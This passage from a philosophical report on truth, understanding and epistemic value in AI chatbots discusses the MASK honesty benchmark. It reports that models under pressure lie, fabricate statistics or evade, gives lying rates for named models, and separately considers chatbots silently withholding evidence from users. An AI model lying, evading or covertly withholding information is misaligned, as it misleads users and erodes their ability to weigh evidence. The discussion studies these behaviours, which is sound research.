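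Elgin argues that science depends on what she calls felicitous falsehoods. The ideal gas law, for example, treats the molecules of a gas as if they took up no space and exerted no forces on each other. No real gas is like that, but the law helps physicists understand real gases. Elgin concludes that understanding doesn't have to be true, though it must have some grounding in fact. Kvanvig takes the less radical view that truth is one of several epistemic goods and that the others don't reduce to it.

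Pritchard replies that someone who loved the truth wouldn't spend their life collecting truths by repeatedly adding two. He defends the claim that truth is the only fundamental epistemic good, but rejects the claim that all truths are equally good and we should collect as many as possible. To find out which truths matter, he suggests looking at what an intellectually virtuous inquirer would pursue. Such a person wants a firm grasp of how things are, so their desire for truth leads them to seek understanding. He thinks Goldman's version of veritism can't escape Elgin's objection this way because it is committed to simply counting true beliefs.

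This reply may not be stable. Pritchard raises a dilemma for the simpler idea of valuing only interesting truths. If being interesting is a further epistemic good, the view is no longer veritism. If it is a practical matter, a large number of trivial truths is still better from a purely epistemic point of view. A critic could raise the same dilemma about the depth that his virtuous inquirer looks for. He also concedes that there is no precise way to measure depth, whereas a benchmark has to produce a number.

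He is more convincing about the gas law. Physicists who use it know that it is an idealisation, so they don't believe anything false. People can also understand a subject despite a few mistaken beliefs about minor points. But chatbots also explain gases to people who aren't physicists. Suppose one tells a student that gas molecules take up no space. She takes this literally, and correctly predicts that halving the volume of air in a sealed syringe will roughly double its pressure. She has gained one false belief and several true ones. A claim-by-claim checker would mark the sentence about molecules as an error, and on Goldman's measure the overall result depends on which questions she is interested in. The model could have avoided the problem by saying that the law treats molecules *as if* they took up no space.

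None of the benchmarks or experiments described so far scores a user's grasp of a subject. They mostly ask for an answer to a set question, often while the chatbot is still open. A better test would resemble a school exam. After a conversation about tides, a researcher could close the chatbot and ask the user what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away. Someone who understands tides could work out that the Moon's effect on them would be much weaker (about an eighth as strong), but someone who had memorised a sentence about gravity could not. A veritist can count right answers to questions like this. These counts are enough for comparing two chatbots, even if, as Elgin might reply, right answers are only a symptom of understanding.

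### Honesty under pressure

Honesty depends on the relation between what a model says and what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and aims to make someone accept it. One of their examples is whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. It was 11.4%, so there are four possibilities:

| | Says it was above 5% | Says it was not |
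|---|---|---|
| Believes it was above 5% | True and honest | False, and a lie |
| Believes it was not | True by accident, but a lie | False but honest |

A factuality benchmark gives full marks to both answers in the "above 5%" column and none to the others, so it can't separate honest mistakes from lies.

MASK separates them in four steps, using 1,500 examples that people wrote or checked:

1. Researchers give the model a prompt that puts it under pressure to say something false.
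2. They ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two related questions if the answer is yes or no.
3. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If not, the model has no belief on the matter and can't lie about it.
4. A judge model works out what the first reply claimed, and a program compares that with the belief.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a paper on adjusting models' internal activity to make them more honest, lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. They include asking a model to stand by an earlier falsehood, to make up statistics, and to continue a draft that contains false claims.

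Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten leading models in their main comparison. Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o lied in 44.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6%. Yet highly capable models mostly got more than 70% of the facts right when asked neutrally. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The link between computing power and lower honesty may partly come from the method, because smaller models more often lack a consistent belief and so have fewer chances to lie.

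These replies may not be lies. Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether it had just told the truth. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. Hand labels on 150 examples agreed with the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. These results give the verdicts decent support, but many could still be wrong.

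MASK has the same weakness as the hallucination rate. It doesn't count evasion as lying, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score. No model was openly honest more than 46% of the time, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded or had no settled belief in at least 27% of cases. MASK also doesn't count lies of omission.

Later models haven't always done better. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI set itself a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK, then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. The company justified this by saying it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still includes MASK, with a result that the company corrected five days after publication.

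A veritist has good reason to care about all this. Suppose a model's beliefs about some yes-or-no questions are right 90% of the time, and under pressure it lies about 30% of them, regardless of whether its belief is right. It will say something true only 66% of the time. If a is the accuracy of its beliefs and l is the rate of lying, lying costs it:

l × (2a − 1)

Suppose a model states the opposite of what it believes on 30% of true-or-false questions. This lowers the accuracy of its answers by 24 percentage points if its beliefs are 90% accurate, but by only 6 if they are 60% accurate, because more of the lies turn out to be true. The same rate of lying therefore lowers accuracy more as models learn more. (The calculation is this report's own.) Ordinary factuality benchmarks don't measure this loss because they don't put models under pressure to lie. They also omit the effect on people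 who never spoke to the model. For example, a misleading press statement may deceive its readers, though not the person who asked for it.

Veritists and their critics disagree about lies that leave nobody worse informed. Lying was a mildly good practice in Olsson's simulation by Goldman's measure, because people still ended up closer to the truth. Someone who thinks the liars still did wrong can call it a moral wrong, and a veritist has no reason to disagree.

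### Paternalism and the loss of skill

Courts keep some relevant evidence from juries, such as hearsay and details of a defendant's past crimes. In a 1991 paper, Goldman argued that withholding evidence is sometimes right even from a purely epistemic point of view, and even when sharing it would be easy. Jurors may give a past crime too much weight, and may reach the truth more often if they never hear about it. He called such withholding epistemic paternalism because the court interferes with what jurors learn, without asking them, in order to improve their beliefs.

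Suppose a chatbot leaves out a discredited study because readers would take it too seriously. If 80% of readers reach the right conclusion when they see all the evidence, and 85% do when the study is omitted, Goldman's measure favours omitting it.

Several objections to withholding evidence are themselves about truth. Whoever selects the evidence may get it wrong, which was Mill's complaint about censors. Courts exclude evidence under public rules, and lawyers can contest each exclusion, but a chatbot's user may never find out that anything is missing. An omitted study might also matter to a question the user asks later. Marchal and colleagues worry about personalised systems that classify a fact as too complex, distressing or irrelevant for a particular person.

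The objection about consent is that adults are entitled to weigh the evidence for themselves, even if they do it badly. Someone who asks for a one-line answer has arguably agreed to leave the weighing to the model, so this objection applies mainly to omissions that users wouldn't expect or want.

Relying on a model may also make people worse at reasoning without one. The experiments on uptake found that people check much less when they have an AI answer, but that only shows reliance in the moment. Marchal and colleagues cite two studies on skill itself. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who use AI at work and found that those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Stadler and colleagues (2024) had students research a scientific question with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The ChatGPT users found the task easier but gave weaker reasons for their conclusions.

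These results are a warning, but neither study tracked people long enough to show that anyone had lost a skill. The effect probably depends on how a chatbot behaves. Marchal and colleagues also cite work on designs that make people think. In one experiment they cite, Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people got better at spotting bad arguments when an AI asked them questions about the reasoning instead of explaining it.

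A veritist could weigh skill against immediate accuracy when comparing two hypothetical chatbots, one that gives answers and one that gives hints.

| | Users right with the chatbot | Users right without it, after months of use |
|---|---|---|
| Gives answers | 90% | 55% |
| Gives hints | 82% | 70% |

The chatbot that gives answers leads to more true beliefs as long as users face fewer than about 35% of their questions without it. Above that share, the chatbot that gives hints does better. A test that people take with the chatbot open will always favour the one that gives answers. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to take the chatbot away after some months and compare its users with people who never had it.

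These arguments treat autonomy, the ability to reach conclusions for oneself, as a way of protecting truth in the long run. A veritist can accept that, and how much protection it gives is an empirical question. The claim that autonomy is valuable in itself is much harder to test. If a model were always right, always available and impossible to corrupt, people who relied on it for everything would lose their skills but never form a false belief as a result. Anyone who thinks these people would still be missing something values autonomy for its own sake.

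A veritist could reply by drawing on Pritchard's treatment of skill. A chef would be disappointed if delicious food appeared by magic, because she also wants to have made it. Achievements are valuable in general, in cooking as much as in inquiry, so the value of working out an answer needn't be specifically epistemic. This saves veritism as a theory of epistemic value, but it doesn't settle how much truth is worth giving up for autonomy. That will vary even for one person. Someone doing a crossword would be annoyed if a chatbot gave away the answers, but when they ask about the last train, they just want the time.
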